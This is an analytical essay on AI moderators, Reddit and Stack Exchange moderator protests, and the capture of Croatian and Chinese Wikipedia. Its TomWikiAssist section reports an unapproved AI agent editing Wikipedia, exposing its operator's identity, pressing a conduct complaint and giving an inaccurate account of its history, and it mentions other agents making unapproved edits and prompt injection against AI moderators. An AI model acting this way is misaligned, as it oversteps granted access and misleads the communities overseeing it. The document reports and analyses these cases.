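Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's early content rules, is optimistic about AI moderators. He told a Harvard audience that moderation "doesn't work very well", according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* Paid reviewers are badly trained and see traumatic material, and older automated systems miss irony and context. He expects language models to decide more accurately and to explain the rules to users, including in communities like those on Reddit and Discord, as Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* describes.

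*Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) tested six open language models on more than 50,000 posts from hundreds of Mastodon servers, having them judge each post against its server's rules. Experts who reviewed a selection found the models' judgments close to their own. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that performance matters, since participants often mentioned it when they discussed algorithms. If people have good experiences with an AI moderator, they should gradually trust it more.

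Accuracy in such tests means agreement with experts or moderators, but acceptance seems to depend on agreement with members. A model that perfectly imitated r/ChangeMyView's moderators would score 100 percent but disappoint as many members as the moderators do.

Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, objects to accuracy as a goal for a more basic reason. Accuracy requires a correct answer, and some posts have none that all reasonable people would accept. Huang compares moderation with the US Supreme Court, which decided 43 free-speech cases in 20 years. At least one justice dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided five to four. If a platform defined one perfect standard and enforced it everywhere, it would impose one set of values on people who disagree for good reasons.

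Huang therefore proposes different tests for easy and hard cases. In easy cases, where the answer is clear, a moderator should be accurate, fast and open about what it did. In hard cases, it should give good reasons and let the people affected take part. Language models would contribute most by separating hard cases from easy ones, writing explanations, finding context for human reviewers and helping users participate.

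The Supreme Court comparison exaggerates the problem, because the court mostly takes cases that lower courts found difficult. In Alipour and colleagues' moderation logs, at most 8 percent of comments were disputed, even in subreddits about controversial subjects. Accuracy remains a sensible goal for the great majority of posts. Huang also argues that language models are too slow and expensive for easy cases, but that argument is less convincing now that Reddit's Rules Hub applies one to ordinary posts.

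His proposal also depends on a model's ability to recognise a hard case. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content* (2025) is mildly encouraging. It asked 1,854 Americans and six reasoning models which of two posts was more likely to break a policy, and found that people and models responded similarly to difficult choices. But comparing two posts is simpler than deciding about one, and a model may find a case easy because it doesn't know the community's custom.

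Pan and colleagues' findings on hard cases are a problem for Huang as well as for Willner. The posts in their study were deliberately hard to judge, and the outcome still mattered far more to participants than who decided. Participants received no reasons for the decisions, though, and good ones might have changed that result. A community could test this by asking members about decisions that went against them. If an AI moderator's explanations work as Huang hopes, members who lost a dispute should rate its authority higher when they received specific reasons and could reply. The reasons should make little difference to them if only accuracy counts.

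Huang's argument is partly about what makes authority justified, so survey results cannot settle it. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern, that language models generate their own tiny rules, "rules by the millions", which escape ordinary oversight, rather than really applying the few rules they are given. If that is right, an AI moderator could remove a post because of a pattern that nobody chose and then write a polite explanation that cites rule 4. The member might accept the explanation and see the moderator as more legitimate, even though the rule had little to do with the decision.

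A volunteer moderator can also invent a reason, but a language model can do it convincingly for every member in every case. Zhou and colleagues warn that platforms could use findings like theirs to write messages that keep people posting without treating them any better. As a model gets better at winning members' acceptance, that acceptance becomes weaker evidence that it deserves its authority.

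For the same reason, the lack of an effect in the loan study is a poor argument against human oversight. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reviews the reasons lawyers and human rights bodies give for involving people in moderation, including correcting errors and bias, stopping a system that fails, protecting the dignity of the people it judges and making sure somebody is accountable. Some of these reasons are contested, and some may not apply to a hobby forum. But a moderator who reverses 50 wrongful removals has helped 50 members, whether or not anyone in the community thinks the system is fairer.

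## How members and moderators fight decisions they reject

People who reject a decision can complain, protest together, leave for another community, evade the decision or try to influence whoever makes the next one. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) describes moderators as negotiating their position with the platform's operators, other moderators and the members they govern. Moderators can be protesting against Reddit while also facing protests from their subscribers.

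Anyone with an account can complain, and it takes only the time to write a message. One complaint rarely changes much, but complaints can work when a company learns something new from them. Discord acted on its wrongful bans after a user worked out that grid-like pictures were causing them, and moderators who objected to Rules Hub got Reddit to concede that it couldn't yet replace AutoModerator. Complaints are less effective when the company already knew about the objection when it made its decision. Some platforms consult users through official councils, but Matias wrote in a post for the Social Media Collective (2016), a Microsoft research group, that such councils usually leave users with minimal power.

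### The Reddit blackout of 2015

Moderators had a stronger tactic. They could make a subreddit private, so that almost nobody could read it or post in it and Reddit might lose advertising revenue. Individual moderators had done this before, mostly to keep out hostile crowds or show displeasure with their own subscribers. On 2 and 3 July 2015, the moderators of many of Reddit's most popular subreddits did it together.

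The immediate cause was Reddit's sudden dismissal of Victoria Taylor, an employee who helped run its question-and-answer sessions with well-known guests. Two moderators of the subreddit that hosted the sessions later wrote that they had closed it without meaning to start a protest. Others soon added demands for better communication and better moderation tools. Reddit's management responded within hours and promised both, according to *What Just Happened on Reddit* (Social Media Collective, 2015), which Matias wrote days later.

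In *Going Dark* (2016), Matias asked why some communities joined the Reddit blackout and others did not. Moderators closed 2,278 subreddits, equal to about 4 percent of the 52,735 active ones he analysed. He interviewed moderators, read hundreds of discussions and posted his statistical ideas in public threads, where Reddit users helped him correct them.

Subreddits were more likely to join the protest if their moderators had more work or riskier work, and if they had more moderators. Moderators who took part in forums about Reddit itself were also more likely to join, while isolated subreddits were less likely to. Moderators who participated more in their own subreddit's conversations were less likely to close it, perhaps because they would be shutting out people they knew. These correlations come from a single protest, but they suggest that moderators needed colleagues and contacts as well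 as grievances.

The protest also created problems for the moderators. Many had closed their subreddits without visibly discussing it with subscribers, some of whom compared this with the way Reddit treated its moderators. A few who acted alone lost their positions after other moderators reversed the decision. Some moderators kept their subreddits open because their members needed urgent support, and subscribers who favoured the protest criticised them for it.

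Matias concluded that the moderators succeeded, and they did quickly win a promise from Reddit. But the promise was easy to make, and worries about moderation tools were again part of the protest eight years later.

### The Reddit blackout of 2023

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its application programming interface (API), which outside programs use to read and post on the site. Many people used Reddit through outside apps, and moderators relied on outside tools. Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) describes worries about moderation and about access for disabled users. The protesters' statements in the research dataset *Reddit blackout announcements* (2024) also express fear that Reddit would eventually remove its old interface.

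More than 7,000 subreddits went private from 12 June, according to GroupLens' *The Reddit Blackout*. Most had planned to stay closed for two days. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told employees in a memo that "like all blowups on Reddit, this one will pass as well". The memo leaked and persuaded some moderators to keep their subreddits closed longer, and more than 6,000 were still private on 14 June, as Morris (2023) reported. Traffic fell by 6.6 percent that week, according to one estimate in Platformer's *What we’re learning from the Reddit blackout*.

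Reddit waited out the blackout. Before it began, the company had announced that it would restore access to a data-archiving tool popular with moderators, but an organiser quoted in Platformer's *Reddit doubles down* said the company had "budged microscopically". Soon 80 percent of the 5,000 largest subreddits were open again, according to company figures reported by Gizmodo. Reddit later dismissed the moderators of several holdouts. It kept the fees, and popular apps such as Apollo closed.

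Huffman also challenged the moderators' right to speak for users, calling them "landed gentry" and saying he might let users vote them out. The criticism was partly fair, since founders and their appointees had closed communities that members could not reopen, but it was also convenient, because Reddit had benefited from the same arrangement for years. Three of the last large holdouts, r/aww, r/pics and r/videos, then reopened under protest rules that members had voted for, Gizmodo Australia reported. In r/pics, members could post only pictures of the comedian John Oliver.

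Several differences could explain why the second protest achieved less. In 2015 moderators asked for attention and tools, whereas in 2023 they asked Reddit to reverse a business decision shortly before it went public. The 2015 protest was a surprise, but in 2023 the company knew that most subreddits planned to reopen after two days. A person quoted in *Reddit protest blackouts crushed* called the 48-hour plan "kind of a silly thing". Reddit had also changed from a loosely organised site into a company with standardised governance, according to *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025), which compares the two protests. Two protests are too few to separate these causes.

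In 2024 Reddit began requiring moderators to get staff approval before making a public subreddit private. Moderators can therefore no longer repeat the blackout in the same form unless the company allows it. Westenberg, in *Reddit's Anti-Protest Policy Exposed*, interprets the change as a sign that Reddit can't keep its character as a user-run site.

### The Stack Exchange strike

Moderators at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, went on strike in the same month and had more success. The network's largest site is Stack Overflow, a site for programmers whose members elect their moderators. In December 2022 Stack Overflow had banned answers written by ChatGPT because they often looked right but were wrong. At the end of May 2023 the company told moderators that in nearly all cases they could no longer remove posts or suspend users for suspected AI authorship. It said that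 detection software was often mistaken and that moderators were driving away genuine newcomers. The moderators replied that the policy also stopped them from acting on their own judgment, and that the company had privately given them a stricter version than the one it published.

The strike began on 5 June. The sites stayed open to readers, but the strikers stopped closing questions, deleting posts and handling members' reports. They also switched off programs that volunteers had written and ran, including SmokeDetector, which found spam. After two months of negotiations, the two sides agreed on a policy that let moderators remove posts showing certain signs of AI authorship. The company also made commitments about consulting moderators on later policies and publishing the sites' data. The strike ended in early August.

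The strikers had a narrower demand than Reddit's protesters, and meeting it would not cost the company a new source of revenue. They also stayed on strike for as long as the talks lasted, instead of announcing an end date. Their dispute was over enforcement, which they could plausibly claim to understand better than the company. The agreement shows that the moderators had bargaining power, but it doesn't show that they were right about every removal, since the company had a valid point about false accusations.

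### What moderators can still withhold

A strike puts pressure on a platform if the stoppage costs it more than a concession would. The obvious cost is replacing the labour. In a companion to their study of moderation logs, Li, Hecht and Chancellor estimated that Reddit's moderators worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At about $20 an hour, that comes to $3.4 million a year, or 2.8 percent of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The true figure was higher because the logs omit messages and team discussions, but Reddit could probably have afforded to replace the labour.

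The moderators' power therefore came from their ability to close subreddits, their control of many of the tools, and their knowledge of their communities, as well as from the hours they worked. A paid stranger could remove spam from the bicycle subreddit on the first day but would not know that members may advertise on Fridays. Reddit has since restricted the power to close subreddits. It is also moving outside tools onto its own developer platform, The Next Web reported. If volunteers tried to shut down a tool like SmokeDetector there, the company could stop them or run a substitute.

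An AI moderator weakens the third source of power, which money alone could not easily replace. If the community has written its customs into a prompt, the model can keep applying them after the volunteers stop. When Reddit dismissed moderators in 2023, it still had to find people willing to take over. With an AI moderator already running, Reddit could leave the job to the software for weeks.

Matias's findings suggest the same. Moderators with more work and larger moderator teams were more likely to join the 2015 blackout. If AI moderators reduce the work and communities recruit fewer volunteers, future protests may have less support, even among people who agree with the demands. But this extrapolates a long way from one weekend in 2015. The AI moderator could also become a grievance itself, as AI-written answers did at Stack Exchange.

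Volunteers could still stop supervising the model. The company might barely notice at first, because removals would continue and only their quality would suffer. In the earlier example of a community with 1,000 comments a day, about 20 harmless comments would stay removed each day, mostly unnoticed. A strike by supervisors would hurt the company more slowly than a blackout, and much of the harm would fall on members.

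AI moderators could make it easier to protest by changing a community's rules. Enforcing the John Oliver rule by hand took work, but an AI moderator could apply it to every picture in r/pics within seconds. The platform could prevent this by making its own instructions outrank the community's. Members could also protest by not posting, since moderation software can't replace their posts. But getting thousands of members to stop is much harder than getting a few moderators to change a setting.

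All of this assumes that the platform controls the agent. A community that runs its own constitutional agent on an independent Mastodon server could switch the agent off or tell it to support a boycott. Ordinary members would benefit only if they had some control over the operator.

### Leaving, evading and influencing

A member can leave a community at any time, though this means losing its company and a reputation built up there. Leaving protects the member from further decisions but puts little pressure on moderators unless many members leave at once. Founding a rival community is harder, because an empty forum attracts nobody and the founders need a place outside the old authority's control. After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate for harassment in June 2015, some of its users created new subreddits, which Reddit quickly banned too, and others left the site, according to *Behavior Change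 in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021).

Most people seem to stay on a platform after it closes their community. In 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 subreddits in the "Great Ban". *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) uses 16 million comments by 16,828 people who had been active in 15 of them. In an earlier analysis of this dataset, Cima and colleagues found that about 16 percent of the users left Reddit. Most of them had used notorious subreddits, and the company wanted them to change or leave, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would leave over bad moderation in an ordinary community, such as a bicycle forum. Smith (2023) noted that the alternatives to Reddit during the 2023 protest were not under one company's control but were much smaller.

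Evasion means staying and getting around the decision, for instance by returning under another account or disguising a forbidden post. Anyone can try it, at the risk of little more than another ban. It can succeed for one person without changing the rule for anybody else, and it often makes things worse for others because moderators respond with measures such as limits on new accounts.

Members can try to influence human moderators by persuading, befriending, flattering and sometimes threatening them. After one moderator closed a gaming subreddit to pressure a game company, angry subscribers published the moderator's private information. Befriending moderators works best for regular members. Even strangers can make threats, which do the most damage to moderators who can be identified.

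Members can't harass an AI moderator at home or influence it through friendships, but it has to read what they write, which exposes it to prompt injection. A member may try to steer a decision through the post itself, or through many posts that gradually change what the system treats as normal. Developers can make this harder, but the member can try again with almost no effort. Anyone who can post can try this, including a newcomer whom human moderators would have ignored.

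### TomWikiAssist

In March 2026, human editors on Wikipedia fought an AI agent that none of them had approved. The account, TomWikiAssist, began editing in the first week of the month, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. It wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting, including a new article on Long Bets, a site for public predictions. Editors who check new articles recognised the style and flagged the account on 6 March. The agent then disclosed that it ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, and added to its user page that it took responsibility for checking its sources.

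This didn't satisfy the editors. Wikipedia has long required approval for bots, and a guideline already said not to use language models to write articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another blocked the account indefinitely, sometime between 6 March, when editors flagged the account, and 12 March, when the agent published a post about the block.

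Blocked users can usually still edit their own discussion page. Less than a week after the block, the editor who had imposed it used that page to ask the agent what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length and named a man as its operator, possibly breaking Wikipedia's rule against revealing people's identities. An editor tried the "kill switch" again, but this time it failed. The agent's public code later showed evidence that the operator had changed the program between attempts.

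The agent then wrote a conduct complaint citing three Wikipedia policies. It objected that an editor had called it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It also called the kill switch harassment and the questions about its operator an attack on a private person, although it had volunteered the operator's name itself. The block kept it from formally filing the complaint, so it asked an uninvolved editor to file it. In response, editors also removed its access to the discussion page.

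The agent continued the dispute on a blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It accepted the block as fair but complained about the "interrogation" that followed. "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," it wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Parts of its story were unreliable. It claimed to have edited for weeks before anyone objected, but The Wikipedian's dates leave only a few days, and one post omitted its conduct complaint.

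It is also unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, an executive at a financial technology firm, said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026). Jacobs thought Wikipedia lacked important articles that the agent could add, and called the block an overreaction. The case shows that an operator with an agent can produce a detailed complaint in the language of a community's own policies, and that volunteers then have to spend time dealing with it. It does not show that an AI agent will resent a sanction, since the idea of writing about the experience may have come from Jacobs.

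After the block, on 20 March, editors adopted a stricter rule that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use the models to suggest corrections to their own writing and to help with translation. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and Information Age gives the count as 40 to 2. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, argued that an agent running all day can cause far more disruption than a person. Another editor emphasised the value of an encyclopedia written by people, an objection that would still apply if models improved.

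Undisclosed agents are harder to deal with. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used connections that disguised its origin. In October the Wikimedia Foundation said that OpenAI's agents had attempted unapproved edits, some apparently meant to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites (Greig, 2026). None of the edits appeared on the site. Rules have no effect on an agent that doesn't consult them, so Wikipedia also needs filters and people who look for such edits.

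These cases are much weaker evidence about an AI moderator that a community has chosen. TomWikiAssist wrote articles, had no power over anyone and answered to an outsider, so it was closer to an unwelcome member than to a moderator. Wikipedia's editors have accepted automation with real power when it went through their approval process. ClueBot NG, for example, has used machine learning to undo suspected vandalism since 2010. The March rule covers article text and does not forbid an agent that helps enforce policies.

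However, members would probably ask the same questions about an appointed agent that the editors asked about TomWikiAssist: who was responsible for it, who had told it what to do and how to stop it. Members who had voted for an AI moderator would have answers from the start. If an administrator installed one without asking them, members could well show some of the hostility that TomWikiAssist met, but towards an agent they couldn't block.

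### Which forms will grow

The table compares a community where an AI moderator does most of the enforcement with the same community moderated by volunteers. The confidence ratings are judgments, since nobody has measured resistance before and after such a change.

| Form of resistance | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | More complaints, and longer ones | High | Messages to moderators fall relative to the number of removals |
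| Strikes and blackouts by moderators | Fewer, and less effective, where the platform runs the AI | Fairly high | A platform reverses a major decision because volunteers stop supervising its AI |
| Protest by members against the AI itself | More at first | Low | Communities adopt AI moderators without organised opposition |
| Leaving and founding rivals | More new communities, most of which stay small | Moderate for the first part, high for the second | Founders do not use AI to replace a moderation team, or large groups often move together |
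| Evasion | Less by simple disguise, more by people who test what the model misses | High for the first part, moderate for the second | Simple disguises keep working, or successful evasions do not spread between communities |
| Influence | Less through friendship, more through text aimed at the model | High | Attempts to steer the model become rare after members learn that they fail |

Complaints will probably increase because language models make them easy to write, both for people and for agents like TomWikiAssist. An AI moderator can also answer them with little effort, so human moderators' workload depends on how many complaints they agree to read. If they read very few, a well-founded complaint could be harder to notice among many well-written ones.

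The prediction about rival communities is less certain because AI moderation makes them easier to start but can make them less worth joining. A founder who once had to recruit volunteers could use an agent to moderate all day. But members who move gain less if the new community uses the same model, and persuading them to move is as hard as before. A rival with its own server and its own choice of model would offer a more genuine alternative.

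The effect of evasion depends on how many communities share a model. A disguised word that gets past one subreddit's filter may fail in another, while a weakness in a shared model could be exploited in thousands of communities until the operator fixes it. Attempts to influence a shared model could also affect many communities at once. Some of the pressure will move from the software to the people who can change it, as members who once argued with a volunteer moderator try to find out who writes the model's prompt.

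## How a small group takes control of a community

Members who dislike an AI moderator's decisions can try to persuade whoever writes its prompt, or try to take over that role. A small group captures a community when it takes over the community's governing powers and uses them for its own ends, against the community's stated rules. Capture goes further than favouritism, such as a moderator bending one rule to let a friend advertise, because the captors decide what the rules are and who applies them. Political economists likewise distinguish bribing an official to overlook a law from "state capture", in which private interests shape the law itself.

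The best-known online case is the Croatian edition of Wikipedia. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people to find out how a small group took control there and why the similar Serbian edition seemed to escape a takeover. The interviewees were editors from the two editions and people who work across all of Wikipedia.

### How Croatian Wikipedia fell

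Volunteers started the Croatian edition of Wikipedia in February 2003. Between 2005 and 2007 its founders became much less active, and a second generation of administrators took over. According to a founder of the Serbian edition, one of them was for a time "practically the only active bureaucrat". Bureaucrats can appoint administrators, so nobody could join the leadership without being on good terms with this person's circle.

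Another administrator then filled positions with allies. A steward, an elected volunteer with special powers across all editions, told the researchers that these allies included two checkusers, who can see the internet addresses behind accounts and so discover when one person is running several. The steward said that one of the two later fabricated such data to defend against an accusation.

The group also moved its discussions to private channels on Discord and Telegram. A former editor said that a few people settled their positions there and then presented them to everyone else as more or less unanimous. Editors of other editions also talk privately, for instance to collect evidence before making a complaint, but they are supposed to make important decisions in public.

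Administrators blocked their critics and cited rules to justify it, although the edition had no written policy on blocking. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Others repeatedly deleted another editor's work on LGBT subjects, citing supposed faults in language or style.

The group also used sockpuppets, extra accounts through which one person pretends to be several. These accounts swayed discussions and elections to official posts, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*. The administrator known as Kubura had about 80 of them. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) describes Kubura as the group's leader.

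Readers could see the results in articles about the Second World War. Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime ran the Jasenovac camp, which the English, German, French and Spanish editions called a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave estimates by known Holocaust deniers as much weight as those by historians.

Outsiders knew about the problem long before anyone fixed it. In 2013 Croatian newspapers reported on the bias, and the education minister told students to avoid the site. The Record reported that several editors tried to take control from the group and failed. In November 2020 a public discussion open to editors from all Wikimedia projects led to Kubura being banned from all of them. The Record's headline attributes the ban to Wikimedia, but Smallbones attributes it to this discussion. Other administrators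 lost their posts around the same time, largely through the efforts of volunteers.

In June 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert, who concluded that the group had controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020. The group therefore kept control for about seven years after its conduct became national news. The expert described institutions "taken over by an organised and ideologically aligned group".

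### Why Serbian Wikipedia seemed to escape

The Foundation's expert partly blamed the decision to create separate national editions for speakers of nearly the same language. Kharazian and colleagues point out that this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Serbian and Bosnian editions are separate too. They propose that capture becomes likely when three conditions occur together.

A community must be valuable to the group that takes it over. The Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia each reached about 4 million devices a month, compared with 1 million for the Bosnian edition. Both also had readers who liked a national version of history. The Serbo-Croatian edition reached 2 million devices, but it offered nationalists little, and one Serbian editor described it as a place for outcasts.

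The second condition is that few people can obtain office in the early years. On Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, office was easy to obtain. According to its founder, anyone who stayed and edited for a month could become an administrator, and anyone who stayed for two could become a bureaucrat. This prevented any one clique from controlling appointments. Another editor recalled that the edition was split about evenly between liberals and right-wingers, who could monitor each other.

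The third condition is that personal relationships matter more than formal rules. Croatian Wikipedia's page about administrators still had no procedure for removing them in June 2021. Serbian Wikipedia had a removal procedure, and it limited voting in administrator elections to accounts that were at least three months old and had made enough recent edits, which makes it harder to vote with sockpuppets. Serbia also had a Wikimedia chapter, a registered nonprofit whose public work made a takeover harder to hide.

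These explanations are less certain than the events. The Serbian edition differed from the Croatian in both openness and formality, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more. Kharazian and colleagues expect a community with only one of these protections to face a medium risk, but neither edition was in that position. The Serbian edition also had more editors, with an average of 318 active each month since 2016, compared with 181 in the Croatian edition.

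The capture may also partly explain the missing rules, since administrators who wanted to keep their posts had no reason to write a procedure for removing themselves. The evidence about the early years, before the group took over, comes mostly from people's memories of events more than 15 years earlier, and an important witness to the Croatian edition's failings had founded the Serbian edition. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, and two former administrators whom others accused of leading the capture did not answer interview requests.

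The comparison has been less clear since 30 March 2026, when the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six editors of Serbian Wikipedia, including administrators, from all its projects. News media mostly described them as nationalists. But *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) cites an experienced editor who said that the six had no apparent connection to each other and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The Foundation gave no public reasons, so it is unclear whether a small group was taking control of the edition. Either way, its early openness doesn't seem to have lasted, since by April 2026 it had only 10 active administrators for more than 700,000 articles.

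### Rule by a few is common

Power becomes concentrated in many communities even when nobody sets out to capture them. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested Michels's prediction that a few people will come to rule by analysing every edit to 683 of the largest wikis on Wikia between 2004 and April 2010.

The results fit the prediction. Larger wikis were less likely to appoint new administrators. The odds of an appointment were 19 percent lower when a wiki had about 2.7 times as many contributors. Administrators of larger wikis also did more of the administrative work and undid more contributions by experienced members, even after adjustment for the total amount of each activity.

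The sizes of the last two effects are hard to believe, though their direction is more credible. Shaw and Hill report that a 1 percent increase in accounts was associated with a 3 percent increase in administrative edits by administrators. At that rate, a wiki that doubled in size would have eight times as many of these edits, even though the model holds the total number of administrative edits constant.

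Some of this concentration may also be harmless. A wiki with enough administrators doesn't need to appoint more, and experienced members of a large wiki have more people to disagree with. A small group captures a community only when it uses its power against the community's stated rules. Most founders who practise what Schneider calls implicit feudalism have presumably not done this, but they leave their successors a community that is easy to capture.

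Known cases are rare among Wikipedia's more than 300 editions. Kharazian and colleagues found public reports of similar problems on the Azerbaijani, Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions. Editors of the Azerbaijani edition complained of sockpuppets, abusive blocks and decisions made in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups. Their complaint led to the removal of one administrator in 2019, but a steward acknowledged that the problems went deeper. Outsiders may have missed other cases, since few of them can read a small edition's language well enough to notice.

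### Winning elections on Chinese Wikipedia

On Chinese Wikipedia, the people accused of taking control sought power through elections. Overt Defense's *Citing ‘Infiltration and Exploitation’, Wikipedia Bans 7 Chinese Users* (2021) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users and removed the administrator powers of 12 others in September 2021. The Foundation had investigated members of Wikimedians of Mainland China, a group of almost 300 users that it had never officially recognised.

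The Wikimedia Foundation said that people had infiltrated elected bodies and positions with access to personal data, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021). Earlier reports had described campaigning outside Wikipedia to elect mainland administrators. Access to personal data was especially dangerous because some members of the group had reportedly threatened to turn Hong Kong editors in to the national security police.

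The group called the Foundation's actions baseless. One of the banned administrators, known as Techyan, told Fast Company Middle East that he had been due to give a talk on how the group had thrived despite government restrictions. The Foundation cancelled the talk and banned him some weeks later. Nobody has proved that the Chinese government directed the group, and the Foundation did not allege that it had.

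This is weaker evidence of capture than the Croatian case. Unlike sockpuppetry, campaigning can bring in real voters, and a large group is entitled to win some elections. By one count, 38 of the edition's 76 administrators came from the mainland, which is a powerful bloc but not complete control. The argument that this was capture therefore depends on the threats and the misuse of office, which outsiders know about mostly from the Foundation's internal investigation.

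The case shows a limit of formal rules. Requiring voters to have accounts at least three months old will stop a hurried fraud, but not 300 committed people who have edited for years.

### The same steps with an AI agent

Both Wikipedia cases involved human administrators, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. The table compares each step in the capture of Croatian Wikipedia with its equivalent in a community where an agent like Schneider's Govbot governs from a written constitution.

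| Croatian Wikipedia | Community run by an agent | Effect on capture |
|---|---|---|
| The founders drift away | The person who installed the agent loses interest, but it keeps running | Easier, because nobody notices a vacancy |
| One person controls appointments | One person can edit the constitution, the private instructions or the choice of model | Easier if the same person controls all three |
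| Allies become checkusers | Only allies can read the agent's logs | Harder if all members can read them |
| Decisions move to private chats | Private instructions override the public constitution | Easier, because one sentence may be enough |
| Administrators block critics | The agent blocks critics under a rule that looks neutral | Easier, because it needs no willing administrators |
| Sockpuppets vote | Sockpuppets vote on amendments to the constitution | Depends on how well the agent checks voters |
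| Outsiders intervene after a decade | The platform or the model's vendor intervenes | Depends on whether it wants to |

A community run by an agent needs few administrators, so the power to appoint them matters less than the power to change the agent. Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop gets control of the agent in the bicycle repair subreddit. Members will probably notice if the owner deletes "No self-promotion" from the constitution, but they are much less likely to notice a private instruction to treat links to the shop as helpful answers. The owner could also replace the model, which is a cruder method, by testing several models on old disputes and keeping the one that most often sides with the shop.

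Access to the agent's logs would give members some of the checkusers' power to detect abuse. Govbot records its reasons, which is far more than Croatian administrators offered. But the person who writes the agent's instructions may also be able to influence the reasons it records. For example, the agent could follow a private instruction to remove a rival shop's links and cite only the rule against self-promotion. A log that the captor cannot edit, such as Reddit's moderation log, would still show that one shop's links stayed up while the others were removed. This would protect members only if someone other than the captor's allies could read the log and looked for the pattern.

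Sockpuppets could be as useful for keeping control of a community as for taking it. Under the three-to-one threshold in Schneider's example constitution, one person voting with 80 sockpuppets could outvote 26 genuine opponents and pass a change. The same threshold would then protect that person's control, because the 80 votes could block any later reform with fewer than 240 supporters, which is more than Croatian Wikipedia's 181 active editors.

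An agent could check every voter's record without making exceptions for friends. But language models make it easier to run dozens of accounts that chat plausibly for three months before they vote. It's hard to say whether the community or the group trying to take it over would gain more.

A small group might not even need to win a vote if the agent treats its past interpretations as guidance, as in Schneider's example. The group could build up favourable rulings by bringing many carefully chosen disputes while other members ignore the proceedings. The agent would then follow those rulings in later disputes, even though no one had changed the rules.

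### When the rescuer is the captor

The outsiders who rescued Croatian Wikipedia could see a public record of every edit, had authority over the local administrators and did not want to run the edition themselves. A community governed by an AI agent may have no outsider who meets all three requirements.

Reddit could dismiss the moderators of a subreddit that a small group had taken over. But when a model puts the platform's instructions above the community's, the platform is also in the best position to take control. For example, it could tell the model to treat harsh criticism of the platform's advertisers as harassment. Moderators in one subreddit might see only a few odd removals and assume they were ordinary mistakes.

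On an independent Mastodon server, by contrast, no platform can dismiss the operator. Other servers can block it, but that punishes its members as well as whoever took control. The company that supplies the AI model could cut off the operator's access, but it would know little about the community, and the operator could switch to another model. The members' best option would probably be to leave.

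When an outsider removes a community's leaders without giving a reason, members can find it hard to tell whether the outsider has freed the community or taken control of it, even if the outsider means well. The Foundation did not explain the Serbian bans or its November 2026 ban of an Italian contributor who, as The Signpost understands it, had received no warning. It may have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting people who complained.

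### Does a public constitution prevent capture?

Supporters of constitutional agents can argue that an agent has no friends to favour. The group that captured Croatian Wikipedia relied on friendships at almost every step, appointing allies, protecting them and making agreements with them in private. An agent that follows a public constitution would not appoint someone as a checkuser because of a friendship on Telegram. It would also give a community formal rules from its first day, which Croatian Wikipedia lacked for most of its history. One Croatian editor said that the administrators feared only intervention by another administrator. An agent that enforced limits on everyone could be a more reliable check than waiting for another administrator to intervene.

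This argument holds against captors who have to work through the agent, but not against anyone who can change it. An agent without friends will still follow instructions from whoever controls it, and unlike some human administrators, it will not object or leak the private chat. Serbian Wikipedia seems to have benefited from having people in office who disagreed with each other, and relying on a single agent would remove that disagreement along with the favouritism. Administrators on Croatian Wikipedia used a rule against hate speech to silence critics, so applying rules consistently does not protect a community if the captor writes them.

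The opposing argument is that agents make capture easier because they put control in one place. Suppose a captor needs the support of a majority of nine administrators, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of cooperating. The chance that a majority cooperates is about 0.09 percent. If a single operator controls an agent and has the same 10 percent chance of cooperating, the captor succeeds 10 percent of the time, more than 100 times as often.

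But the nine administrators are independent only if different people chose them. If one bureaucrat appoints all nine and picks only allies, the chance is back to 10 percent. Croatian Wikipedia had many administrators but still had a single point of control, as does a subreddit whose top moderator can dismiss the others. An agent would therefore make capture much easier in a community that divides power in practice, as English Wikipedia does, but only somewhat easier in a typical subreddit, which already depends on one person's good behaviour.

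An agent would shorten the process in both cases. Croatian Wikipedia's captors needed years to find and appoint allies, while someone who controls an agent could have it enforce new instructions the same day. This also affects which communities are worth capturing. Kharazian and colleagues found that captors wanted a large, receptive audience, presumably because capture took so much effort. If it takes only a stolen password and one sentence added to the agent's instructions, a bicycle shop might consider a forum of 2,000 people worth capturing.

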